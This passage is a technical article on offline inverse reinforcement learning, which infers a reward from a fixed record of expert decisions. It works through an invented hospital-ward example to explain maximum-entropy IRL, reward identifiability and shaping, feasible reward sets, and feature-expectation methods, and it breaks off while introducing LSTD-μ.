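# Offline inverse reinforcement learning from fixed demonstration datasets

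## Learning a reward from a fixed record of decisions

Offline inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer the goal behind an expert's decisions from a fixed record of those decisions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action, and looks for behaviour that accumulates as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour. "Offline" means that the learner has only the record and cannot use a simulator, run trials on the real system or ask the expert further questions. Each entry in the record holds the state the expert faced, the action the expert took and the state that came next, but no reward.

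The many people who hold records of this kind include, in Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026), a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a marketing analyst with a file of coupon redemptions, and a health economist who wants to measure how physicians trade off risk and benefit when they choose treatments. In medicine, learning by trial and error is almost entirely ruled out. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider it out of the question to deploy a partly trained policy on patients.

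### The decision process and the expert

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $T(s'|s,a)$ for the next state given the present state and action, a distribution $\mu$ over starting states, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$M=(S,A,T,\mu,r,\gamma).$$

"Markov" means the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on how the process got there.

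The following example, an invented hospital ward, is small enough to work through by hand. Each patient is either stable or unwell, and at each step a clinician either waits or treats. A stable patient stays stable with probability 0.9 if the clinician waits and with probability 1 if the clinician treats. An unwell patient stays unwell if the clinician waits and becomes stable with probability 0.5 if the clinician treats.

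A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of each action in each state. The ward's clinicians treat 10% of stable patients and 80% of unwell ones, so $\pi(\text{treat}|\text{stable})=0.1$ and $\pi(\text{treat}|\text{unwell})=0.8$. The discount says how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. A course of decisions is worth

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t),$$

and with the ward's discount of 0.5, a reward three steps away counts for an eighth of the same reward now.

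The occupancy measure is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state-action pair:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\big[p_0(s,a)+\gamma\,p_1(s,a)+\gamma^2p_2(s,a)+\dots\big].$$

Here $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that, $t$ steps after the start, the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. If every patient arrives stable, the clinicians spend 84.6% of this weighted time waiting with a stable patient, 9.4% treating a stable one, 4.8% treating an unwell one and 1.2% waiting with an unwell one.

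Real experts are inconsistent, and the model has to allow for that. The usual way is to suppose that the expert picks better actions more often without always picking the best. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The soft Bellman equation defines it as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads, where the value of a state is a smoothed maximum over the actions available in it:

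$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s',a')\Big].$$

The soft-optimal policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')}.$$

Econometricians have used this rule since the 1980s in what they call dynamic discrete choice, where the agent always takes the best action given private shocks that the analyst cannot see. In machine learning, the agent sees no such shocks and instead earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. Kang proves that, with suitable scaling, the two accounts lead to the same equations, so no record of states, actions and next states can distinguish between them. In the ward, the fitted reward is the same whether the 10% of stable patients who receive treatment had unrecorded symptoms or the clinicians' choices simply varied.

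Suppose someone guesses that the clinicians care only about stability, with a reward of 1 for each step in the stable state and 0 otherwise. Solving the soft Bellman equation gives a value of 3.31 for the stable state and 1.80 for the unwell one. Treating an unwell patient then has a value of $0.5\times(0.5\times3.31+0.5\times1.80)=1.28$, and waiting has a value of $0.5\times1.80=0.90$. The soft-optimal policy therefore treats 59% of unwell patients, and it treats 52% of stable ones. The clinicians treat 80% and 10% respectively, so the guessed reward fits their decisions poorly, partly because it includes no penalty for treatment.

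### A contest between a reward and a policy

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning improves such guesses systematically. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it as a way of choosing among the many behaviours that match an expert's: take the one that shows no preference beyond what the match requires. Later work states it as a contest. In the form that Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, use for the offline problem, it reads

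$$\min_{r}\Big(\max_{\pi}\;\alpha H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r(s,a)]\Big)-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[r(s,a)]+\psi(r).$$

For a fixed reward $r$, the inner maximisation finds the policy with the highest return plus an entropy bonus $\alpha H(\pi)$, which favours randomness. The outer minimisation adjusts $r$ to lower that policy's return relative to that of the expert, whose occupancy measure is $\rho_E$. This raises the reward for state-action pairs the expert visits more often than the policy, and lowers it for those the policy visits more often. The last term, $\psi(r)$, limits how much the reward overfits a small sample.

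Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved that without the restraining term the contest ends with a policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's exactly. The reward behaves like a set of prices, one for each state-action pair, that move until the two patterns of visits agree. (Exact agreement is a bad target when the sample is small. Most pairs in a large problem never occur in it, and the policy would have to avoid every one of them.)

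One round of the contest in the ward, with the guess above as the starting reward, looks like this:

| State and action | Clinicians' occupancy | Occupancy of the policy for the guessed reward | Reward moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, wait | 0.846 | 0.464 | up |
| Stable, treat | 0.094 | 0.500 | down |
| Unwell, wait | 0.012 | 0.015 | down |
| Unwell, treat | 0.048 | 0.021 | up |

The clinicians' column can be filled in by counting. The policy's column depends on where the ward would end up if staff treated half of all stable patients, and nobody has ever run the ward that way. It can be calculated here because the example specifies the transition probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues also knew the transitions when they modelled the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The road map showed exactly where each turn led, so they could compute the learner's expected visits without anyone driving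 the learner's routes.

Without such a map, the usual algorithm learns by acting in the environment. Each round of Ho and Ermon's method samples trajectories from the current policy and trains a classifier to tell them from the expert's. The classifier's output serves as the cost signal for one small policy update. The old samples are then out of date, so the next round needs new ones. Ho and Ermon reported that their method needed little expert data but about as much interaction with the environment as training the simulated experts from the true reward had taken. Learning from a fixed record rules out this sampling. Nobody can run a half-trained policy on the ward to see what happens to patients.

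### Expert data, diverse data and covariate shift

Yue and colleagues divide the record into expert data, which come from the person whose goals the analyst wants to recover, and diverse data, which come from other, often worse, decision-makers and are usually more plentiful. The analyst infers preferences from the expert data and uses the diverse data mainly to see the results of actions that the expert avoids. Among 1,000 entries drawn in proportion to the clinicians' occupancy measure, only about 12 show an unwell patient going untreated, so any estimate of what happens next has to rest on those entries. Records from a ward where staff often waited instead of treating would add many more.

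People must decide whose data count as expert, because the mathematics does not determine it. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023) fits a reward to expert data alone and warns that low-quality demonstrations can carry harmful biases into applications such as clinical decision support. A record of clinicians' decisions presumably reflects staff shortages and habit as well as medical judgement.

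Even when the expert is faultless, the learned policy may meet states that differ from those in the training data, a mismatch called covariate shift. The simplest method it affects is behaviour cloning, which learns the expert's action from the state by ordinary supervised learning and infers no reward. Levine and colleagues restate a known result for a clone that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per decision on states like those in the record, in episodes of $H$ steps. Its expected number of mistakes can grow as $H^2\varepsilon$, because one error can lead to a state unlike any in the record, where the error rate $\varepsilon$ no longer holds and further errors follow. If the expert could also label the states that the clone reaches, the number would grow only as $H\varepsilon$. With an error rate of 1% and episodes of 20 steps, these expressions give 4 and 0.2 mistakes respectively.

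This is a worst-case bound, and cloning does much better when the expert recovers easily from small slips. Ho and Ermon argue that inverse reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it scores whole trajectories rather than single steps, but their argument assumes a learner that can run its policy and see where it ends up. Offline, the shift instead causes what Yue and colleagues call reward extrapolation error, where the inferred reward is wrong on states that the record barely covers. A policy optimised on that reward can head straight for those states. Their remedy includes conservatism, which means deliberately scoring such states low.

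### When cloning is enough

In the ward, a clone consists of two numbers, 10% and 80%. If the aim is a system that does what the clinicians do, for the same patients and with the same treatment, those two numbers are enough and a reward adds nothing. Ho and Ermon ask why one should learn a cost function when the goal is to act like the expert and the cost function does not specify how to act.

"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning", now ten years old, gives some idea of when behavioral cloning works well. On a simulated reaching task, cloning made better use of expert data than the paper's own method. On four simulated walking and running tasks, it performed satisfactorily once it had enough demonstrations. On the hardest task, a three-dimensional humanoid, it never got past 60% of the expert's performance, while the paper's method matched the expert at every sample size. That method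 could use the simulator freely, so the advantage of reward-style learning should be smaller with only a fixed record. It makes sense to fit the clone first in any case, since it takes little compute and gives a baseline for the later methods.

Learning a reward is worth the extra work when the goal is more than copying decisions, most clearly when it is to explain them. A cloned policy leaves a fifth of unwell patients untreated, as the clinicians did, but it doesn't show whether they considered treatment costly or doubted that it worked, which is the sort of thing Kang's health economist wants to know.

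A learned reward can also help predict decisions in new situations. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that drivers weigh 22 road and turn characteristics the same way wherever they are going, so one set of weights served every destination. On 7,403 held-out trips, the most likely route under their maximum-entropy model shared 78.8% of its distance with the route actually driven, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route by expected travel time. A rival model that also inferred a reward, but assigned probabilities to single actions rather than whole routes, reached 77.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from inferring drivers' preferences, and little came from the maximum-entropy refinement.

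The most commonly cited advantage of learning a reward is that it transfers to changed conditions. Suppose the ward acquires a drug that restores stability nine times out of ten instead of half the time. The clone still treats 80% of unwell patients, because it only copies the recorded rate. With a reward, the analyst can solve the soft Bellman equation again under the new probabilities and get a new treatment rate. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) accept this advantage "in principle" in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but qualify it heavily. Many rewards explain the same behaviour, so demonstrations from a single environment determine the reward only in part, and may not determine the part that matters under the new conditions. Demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments can resolve this ambiguity. Their method chooses the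 environments in which the expert will demonstrate next, which is impossible with a fixed record, so the analyst has to hope that the record already covers different environments, such as two hospitals or the periods before and after a change of treatment.

Finally, an analyst who has inferred a reward from a few expert trajectories can use it to score every entry in the record, including the diverse decisions of people who were not experts. The whole record then becomes usable for offline reinforcement learning, which requires rewards in the data. Cloning the expert offers no comparable way to use the non-experts' decisions.

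### The line of work since 2011

Methods for learning from a fixed record go back at least to Klein, Geist and Pietquin (2011). In *Batch, Off-policy and Model-free Apprenticeship Learning*, they objected that the usual algorithms needed complete expert trajectories and a simulator for every intermediate policy, and they replaced the simulation with an estimate built from successive transitions. *Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) addressed the problem under its present name. Two 2023 methods learned a model of the environment from the record and ran the policy inside it: CLARE, which added conservatism and diverse data, and *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, which recast the task as maximum likelihood. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) pointed out that most earlier theory had let the learner query the expert at will, and they worked out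 what can be estimated when the learner can't control which states and actions the data cover. Later work has tried to avoid training a reward and a policy against each other. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) fits a conservative value function instead of explicitly optimising a policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) relaxes a different assumption by combining records from several imperfect demonstrators, each with its own tolerance for error. In September 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues removed the alternation between reward and policy in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*. They train a model of the expert's actions once, recover the values $Q$ from it and then compute the reward from the soft Bellman equation. On benchmark mazes and robot-manipulation tasks, they report that this runs two to three times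 faster than the fastest alternatives, with rewards at least as good.

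## What the record can and cannot tell about the reward

A reward for the invented ward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of state and action. The clinicians' behaviour gives only two facts about them, the 10% treatment rate for stable patients and the 80% rate for unwell ones. Two numbers therefore stay free, however many records the analyst collects. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) extend this count to any finite problem in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward has $nk$ entries and a policy has $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities, which leaves one free number per state.

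### Shaped rewards produce the same behaviour

The freedom has a definite form. Take any reward $r$ and any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. Reward shaping adds the potential of the present state and subtracts the discounted potential expected at the next one:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\Phi(s')].$$

The shaped reward has the same soft-optimal policy as the original. The proof, in the form Kang gives it, starts from the guess that the long-run values under $\tilde r$ are $\tilde Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)$. Adding one number to every action's value in a state adds the same number to the smoothed maximum, so

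$$\log\sum_{a'}\exp\tilde Q(s',a')=\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s',a')+\Phi(s').$$

Substituting this into the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation for $\tilde r$ gives

$$r(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\gamma\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]+\gamma\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s',a')\Big]+\gamma\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]=Q(s,a)+\Phi(s).$$

The two expected potentials cancel, so the guess solves the equation. This solution is unique because applying the right-hand side to any two candidates shrinks the largest gap between them to at most $\gamma$ times its size. In the policy, $e^{\Phi(s)}$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms sum to $\Phi(s_0)$, the potential of the starting state, which no action can change.

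The converse takes two lines. Write $V(s)$ for the smoothed maximum of $Q$ in state $s$. The soft-optimal rule means that $\log\pi(a|s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, and the soft Bellman equation means that $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. Together they give

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

Two rewards with the same policy share the first term, so they differ only by a shaping term with $\Phi=V_1-V_2$. Kang credits this result to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar, who published it for dynamic discrete choice in 2002. Cao and colleagues proved it for the entropy-based model and showed that for every function $V$ there is exactly one reward that has $V$ as its value function and produces the observed policy. Even a record of unlimited length therefore determines $\log\pi$ but not $V$.

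The result depends on the expert sometimes choosing worse actions, with a frequency that reflects how much worse they are. If the expert always took the best action, the record would show which action was best in each state but not by how much. Any positive reward for that action and zero for the others would fit the record, and so would a constant reward, under which every action is optimal.

### Fixing one action's reward

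Econometricians usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that every state $s$ has an anchor action $a_s$ whose reward the analyst knows, and they set that reward to 0. In Rust's model of when to replace a bus engine, the anchor is replacement, because the analyst knows what a new engine costs. Kang derives the rest of the reward in three steps.

1. The soft-optimal rule turns ratios of probabilities into differences of value:
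$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,a_s)=\log\pi(a|s)-\log\pi(a_s|s).$$
Every value in a state follows once the anchor's value is known.

2. For the anchor, the rule gives $Q(s,a_s)=V(s)+\log\pi(a_s|s)$. Because the anchor's reward is 0, the soft Bellman equation gives $Q(s,a_s)=\gamma\mathbb{E}[V(s')|s,a_s]$. Equating the two,
$$V(s)=-\log\pi(a_s|s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')|s,a_s].$$
This is a set of linear equations, one per state, with a single solution. It contains no unknown reward.

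3. With $V$ in hand, $Q(s,a)=V(s)+\log\pi(a|s)$ for every action, and
$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')|s,a].$$

In the ward, waiting can serve as the anchor, with its reward set to zero. An unwell patient who waits stays unwell, so $V(\text{unwell})=-\log 0.2+0.5\,V(\text{unwell})$, which gives 3.22. A stable patient who waits stays stable nine times in ten, so $V(\text{stable})=-\log 0.9+0.5\,(0.9\,V(\text{stable})+0.1\,V(\text{unwell}))$, which gives 0.48. Treating a stable patient has a long-run value of $0.48+\log 0.1=-1.82$. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state, $0.5\times0.48$, gives a reward of −2.06. Treating an unwell patient has a long-run value of $3.22+\log 0.8=3.00$. Subtracting the discounted expected value of the next state, $0.5\times(0.5\times0.48+0.5\times3.22)=0.93$, gives a reward of +2.07.

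The clinicians behave as though the reward for treating an unwell patient were about as large as the penalty for treating a stable one, which seems sensible. The rewards are measured relative to the randomness of the clinicians' choices. Cao and colleagues multiply $\log\pi$ by the weight on entropy, which they take as known, so doubling that weight doubles the recovered reward. The state values are odder, at 3.22 for the unwell state and 0.48 for the stable state. Under this reward, clinicians earn 2.07 by treating an unwell patient and should not mind if a stable patient deteriorates. This follows from setting the reward for waiting to 0 in both states, which assumes that leaving an unwell patient untreated is no worse than leaving a stable one alone.

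Another way to remove the ambiguity is to assume that the reward depends on the state alone. According to Kang, this works when only constant potentials produce a shaping term that is the same for every action. The ward meets this condition, so at most one state-only reward, up to a constant, could fit the clinicians' choices, and none does. The unwell state would have to be worth about 44 more than the stable one to explain why clinicians rarely treat stable patients, but about 5.5 less to explain why they usually treat unwell patients. Changing the size of the reward guessed in the previous section, which rewarded only stability, therefore could not have made it fit.

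Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a 2017 method, is designed to separate an action's appeal into reward and potential. Kang shows that even when training reaches a perfect equilibrium, the method recovers only $\log\pi$, which a count of the clinicians' choices already provides. Splitting $\log\pi$ into reward and potential requires further assumptions, including a state-only reward and a deterministic environment, and patients do not respond deterministically.

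### Rewards that agree on the record and disagree elsewhere

Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that does not restrict the preferences the model can represent. That is right for behaviour in the ward as it stands. To see what happens when the ward changes, give the unwell state a potential of −6 and the stable state 0. The shaping formula turns the anchored reward into a shifted one:

| State and action | Anchored reward | Shifted reward |
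|---|---|---|
| Stable, wait | 0 | +0.30 |
| Stable, treat | −2.06 | −2.06 |
| Unwell, wait | 0 | −3.00 |
| Unwell, treat | +2.07 | −2.43 |

Under the shifted reward, having an unwell patient is bad whatever the clinician does, but treatment makes it slightly less bad. Most people would find this a more accurate description of medicine. Under both rewards, the clinicians treat exactly 10% of stable patients and 80% of unwell ones.

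Now suppose the ward starts admitting frailer patients, and waiting keeps only half of the stable ones stable. Alternatively, suppose it acquires the drug from the previous section, which restores stability nine times in ten. Solving the soft Bellman equation again for each reward gives these treatment rates:

| Ward | Stable, anchored | Stable, shifted | Unwell, anchored | Unwell, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
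| Original | 10% | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Waiting keeps half stable | 6.9% | 15.4% | 82.1% | 77.4% |
| Drug works 90% of the time | 10.2% | 9.7% | 74.1% | 85.5% |

The two rewards can predict changes in opposite directions. When stable patients become more likely to deteriorate, the shifted reward predicts more preventive treatment and the anchored reward predicts less. When the drug improves, the anchored reward predicts that clinicians will use it less often on unwell patients, because a cured patient no longer offers the chance to earn 2.07. For frailer patients, a clone's prediction stays at 10%, between those of the two rewards.

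The cause is the entry of +0.30, which the shaping formula produced by multiplying the discount of 0.5, the potential of 6 and the 10% chance that a stable patient deteriorates while waiting. In the ward with frailer patients that chance is 50%, so the entry would have to be +1.50 to leave behaviour unchanged. The shifted reward is 1.20 short of this, so it acts like the anchored reward with a penalty of 1.20 for leaving a stable patient alone. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping is harmless in every environment when the reward can also depend on the next state, because the shaping term then changes with the transitions. A reward table that depends only on state and action has the old probabilities built into it.

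An analyst who only wants to reproduce the clinicians' decisions in the ward as it was can use either reward. For any other purpose, choosing an anchor makes a medical claim that someone who knows the ward has to justify.

### Evidence from more than one environment

The record can show which reward is right if it covers a change in the environment, such as a later period with the frailer patients. The shifted reward is right if the clinicians treated 15.4% of stable patients and 77.4% of unwell ones in that period, and the anchored reward is right if they treated 6.9% and 82.1%.

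Cao and colleagues prove the general version. Each environment has its own equation $r=\log\pi+V-\gamma\mathbb{E}[V]$, with a different policy and unknown $V$ but the same reward. Equating the two right-hand sides gives one linear equation for each state and action, with two unknowns per state. If the environments differ enough that these equations determine each $V$ up to a constant, the reward is also determined up to an added constant, which affects no decision. The ward with its original patients and the ward with frailer ones meet this condition. If the equations have no solution, no single reward explains both periods, so the clinicians' goals, or something else in the model, must have changed.

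If the two periods differ only slightly, the record may be too small to tell the rewards apart. Suppose waiting kept 88% of stable patients stable in the later period instead of 90%. Clinicians would then treat 9.8% of them under the anchored reward and 10.3% under the shifted reward. Separating those rates reliably would take more than ten thousand entries with stable patients. Cao and colleagues measure this difficulty by how well conditioned the linear equations are, that is, how much a small error in the estimated probabilities changes the solution.

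Observing two experts who discount the future differently can help identify the reward, just as observing experts under different transitions can. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers this case separately and extends the analysis to three environments. However, the analyst would have to know both discount rates, which hospital records rarely document.

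A deadline is more promising. If decisions stop after a fixed number of steps and the reward stays the same throughout, the expert's policy changes as the end approaches. At the last step the expert has no later decisions to plan for, so an analyst who knows what each final state is worth can infer the differences between the actions' rewards directly from the choices. The analyst can then use earlier choices to infer how the expert values the states themselves. Cao and colleagues show that this determines the reward up to a constant, provided that different action sequences lead to sufficiently different patterns of time spent in the states. The record must contain enough decisions at each distance from the deadline, which rules out most data in which patients leave at irregular times.

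The newest results measure the effect of too little variety in the training environments. Villin and colleagues split the error of a transferred reward into a part that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and a bias from aspects of the reward that cannot be learned from any demonstrated environment. More data from the same environments cannot reduce the bias. In simulations with 20 states and 5 actions, they gave each method 100 expert trajectories and measured its worst regret, the most true reward it lost relative to the best policy in any of 1,000 unseen environments. When the training environments were uniformly diverse, inverse reinforcement learning from a single one had a worst regret of 0.18, and rotating through all ten cut it to 0.03. A clone trained in a single environment scored 0.15. In a second set, where the environments differed unevenly, the clone again did better than the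 reward learned from one environment, 0.20 against 0.24.

In these simulations, a reward learned from a single environment transferred slightly worse than simple copying, even though transfer is the usual argument for learning a reward. This is a warning for anyone whose record comes from one hospital under one regime. The simulations used small, randomly generated problems and experts who fitted the model exactly, so the size of the gap may not carry over to real records. The better result from rotating environments does not depend on choosing them carefully, which is encouraging for anyone whose record spans several.

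### Actions that the record never shows

Everything so far assumes that the analyst knows where each action leads. Soft-optimal experts eventually try every action, so a long enough record would show where each one leads. A real record omits some actions, and it omits most of them if the expert almost never makes mistakes. Lazzati and colleagues study the extreme case of an expert who always takes the same action in the same state. They look for the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal.

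Deciding whether a reward belongs to the feasible set requires comparing the expert's action with the alternatives, and therefore knowing where the alternatives lead. If an alternative never appears in the record, its consequences remain unknown even with infinite data. Many transition models then fit the record, and the feasible set depends on which one is true. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the set therefore cannot be learned from partial coverage, and they replace it with two sets that the data do determine. The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every transition model consistent with the record, and the super-feasible set contains those that do so under at least one. The true set lies between them, and no learnable set gives a tighter bound on either side.

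Suppose the ward's clinicians treated every unwell patient and no stable one. Consider a reward of 1 for each step in the stable state, minus 0.2 for each treatment. In the real ward, this reward makes the clinicians optimal, because treating an unwell patient has a long-run value of 0.35 and waiting has a value of 0.18. But their record contains no unwell patient who was left untreated, so it doesn't rule out that such patients recover on their own. If they did, waiting would have a value of 0.93 and the clinicians would be wasting treatments. The reward is therefore in the super-feasible set but not in the sub-feasible set.

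Lazzati and colleagues prove that when the record contains only the expert's own decisions, every reward in the sub-feasible set gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state. This is because an untried action might lead to the same next states as the expert's, in which case only their immediate rewards differ. So a reward that penalizes treatment but rewards later recovery can never be certain to fit such a record, although most people probably think of medicine this way. The remaining rewards are close to a list of which actions to copy.

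Diverse data solve the problem. If the record also includes a ward where staff often left unwell patients alone, the analyst learns that those patients stay unwell, and the reward above moves into the sub-feasible set. The record doesn't need to include treatment of stable patients, because even in the best case, where treatment always kept them stable, its value would be 1.73, compared with 1.85 for waiting.

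### Estimating the sets from a finite record

Two algorithms by Lazzati and colleagues compute these sets. IRLO takes expert data and diverse data, which must include the expert's action in every state the expert visits. It gets the expert's choices from the expert data and estimates the transition probabilities by counting in the diverse data. To test a candidate reward, it computes the highest and lowest long-run value each action could have if the unseen transitions could be anything. The expert data only need to be large enough to show every state the expert visits, regardless of the accuracy required. The number of diverse trajectories needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, the cube of the number of decisions per trajectory, the number of state-action-step combinations covered, and the rarity of the rarest combination.

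With a finite record, IRLO's estimated sets can be wrong in either direction. PIRLO adds a margin for sampling error by considering all transition models close to the estimated one. It accepts a reward as certain only if the expert's action beats the alternatives even in the worst case, and rejects it only if the expert's action loses even in the best case. With high probability, the accepted rewards then all lie inside the true feasible set, and the rewards it has not rejected include that whole set. This guarantee adds a large term to the bound, which grows with the sixth power of the trajectory length and with the rarity of the expert's state-action pairs in the diverse data. For rewards that PIRLO neither accepts nor rejects, the record is not enough to decide. PIRLO can also apply these tests to a reward that another method has produced.

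Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, apply pessimism to the reward itself. Their starting point is a formula for every feasible reward, close to the one Cao and colleagues use:

$$r(s,a)=-A(s,a)\cdot\mathbf{1}\{a\text{ is not an expert action}\}+V(s)-\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

Here $A$ is any non-negative penalty for departing from the expert. It replaces $\log\pi$ because an expert who never errs does not reveal how bad the errors would be. For each choice of $V$ and $A$, the algorithm computes a reward using transitions and expert actions estimated from the record, then subtracts an amount that is larger for state-action pairs with fewer entries. With high probability the estimated reward does not exceed the true one anywhere, which matters because optimising a policy on the reward would steer it toward any overestimate.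 Zhao and colleagues prove that if the two rewards also assign similar values along some nearly optimal policy, a policy planned with the estimate is nearly optimal for the true reward.

The coverage they require concerns a single policy. It is the average ratio between how often that policy visits each state-action pair and how often the record does:

$$\frac{1}{HS}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_h^{\text{eval}}(s,a)}{d_h^{\text{record}}(s,a)}\le C^\star,$$

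with $H$ the number of steps, $S$ the number of states and $d_h$ the probability of visiting a pair at step $h$. If the policy goes somewhere the record never does, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee says nothing. Applied to the ward's discounted occupancies, the measure is 2 for the clinicians' own policy and about 3.8 for the policy from the guessed reward, which treats half of all stable patients. The number of trajectories needed grows in proportion, so judging a reward along that policy would take nearly twice as much data.

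Their upper bound on the data needed also grows with the fourth power of the horizon, the inverse square of the permitted error and, at worst, the square of the number of states. Apart from a factor for covering many candidate rewards at once, this resembles the known data requirement for offline reinforcement learning with given rewards, so they conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is not much harder. Their lower bound grows as fast with the number of states only when there are at least as many actions as states, which is unusual in practice.

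Lazzati and colleagues object that this guarantee is too demanding, since it requires data close to the expert's behaviour and still leaves the expert only approximately optimal for the resulting reward. They note that a reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others makes the expert exactly optimal, whatever the coverage. Their own negative result shows that such a reward adds little to behavioural cloning. The guarantee against overestimates seems more useful for someone who intends to optimise a policy on the reward, while PIRLO's sets suit someone who has to choose between candidate rewards or defend one.

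Neither theory applies directly to the ward's real clinicians. Both assume that the expert's actions are optimal, but these clinicians sometimes treat and sometimes wait, whether the patient is stable or unwell. Under Zhao and colleagues' formula, every action would then count as an expert action, the penalty $A$ would be zero, and the only rewards left would be those under which treating and waiting are equally good. Before applying either theory, an analyst would have to decide that the clinicians were mistaken to treat 10% of the stable patients and to leave 20% of the unwell ones untreated.

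## Estimating a policy's feature expectations from the record

The ward's reward has four entries, but a hospital record may describe each patient with dozens of measurements, and most combinations occur once or never. The usual way to keep the problem small is to describe each state-action pair by a short list of features $\phi(s,a)$ and to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r(s,a)=w\cdot\phi(s,a).$$

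The analyst then only has to find the weights $w$. A policy's feature expectations are the discounted totals of those features that it can expect to accumulate:

$$\mu^\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Because the reward is linear in the features, the policy's expected return is $w\cdot\mu^\pi$. If two policies' feature expectations differ by a distance $\varepsilon$, their returns differ by at most $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$. Someone who doesn't know the expert's weights can therefore do about as well as the expert by matching the expert's feature expectations.

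### Why the fit needs other policies

Abbeel and Ng's max-margin method of 2004 finds the weights by comparing the expert with rivals. As *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (2020) sets it out, the method starts from a random policy and repeats three steps: estimate the current policy's feature expectations, compute new weights, and find the best policy for those weights. The second step looks for the smallest weights under which the expert beats every earlier candidate by a margin:

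$$\min_w\lVert w\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\mu^E\ge w\cdot\mu^{\pi_j}+1\ \text{ for every candidate }\pi_j.$$

Suppose the ward's only feature is "patient is unwell" and every patient arrives stable. The clinicians' discounted expectation is 0.12 unwell steps, and a policy of never treating has 0.18. For the clinicians to beat that policy, the constraint requires a weight of −16.4 or lower, which penalizes illness. The best policy under that penalty treats everyone, so no stable patient becomes unwell. The clinicians have to beat this policy too, which requires a weight of at least +8.3. No weight satisfies both constraints. A reward on this feature depends only on the state, and the previous section ruled out such rewards for these clinicians.

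A second feature, "patient is treated", removes that contradiction. The smallest weights are now −28.5 for each unwell step and −2.6 for each treatment. The next candidate policy treats every unwell patient and no stable one, and the constraints conflict again, this time because the clinicians are inconsistent. Their feature expectations match those of a ward that picks one policy at random for each patient (treat only when unwell for 77% of them, never treat for 13%, always treat for 9%), and no weights can rank such a mixture above all the policies in it.

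The maximum-entropy contest from the first section handles inconsistent experts better. With a linear reward, each round moves the weights in the direction $\mu^E-\mu^\pi$. In the ward example, the weights converge to penalties of 11.4 per unwell step and 3.1 per treatment, and the soft-optimal policy then treats exactly 10% of stable patients and 80% of unwell ones. Restricting the reward to these two features takes the place of the anchor action, because it assumes that the treatment penalty is the same for every patient.

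As with the occupancies in the first section, the record directly gives only the expert's feature expectations, estimated by averaging each trajectory's discounted features over patients. Keeping the recorded states and substituting a candidate policy's actions doesn't give the candidate's feature expectations. The feature "unwell" depends only on the state, so its estimate would be 0.12 for every policy, including never treating. *Learning "What-if" Explanations* instead models how each patient would have responded to other treatments. Klein, Geist and Pietquin developed a method that needs no such model.

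### Least squares in place of a simulator

Their method, LSTD-μ, uses the fact that a feature expectation has the same form as a long-run value. If a policy's reward were 1 for each unwell step and 0 otherwise, its value would be the expected discounted number of unwell steps. Each component of $\mu^\pi$ is therefore the value of the policy under a reward equal to one feature, as Klein (2013), in *Contributions à l'apprentissage par renforcement inverse*, explains at length. Like any value, it obeys a Bellman equation, with the features in place of the reward:

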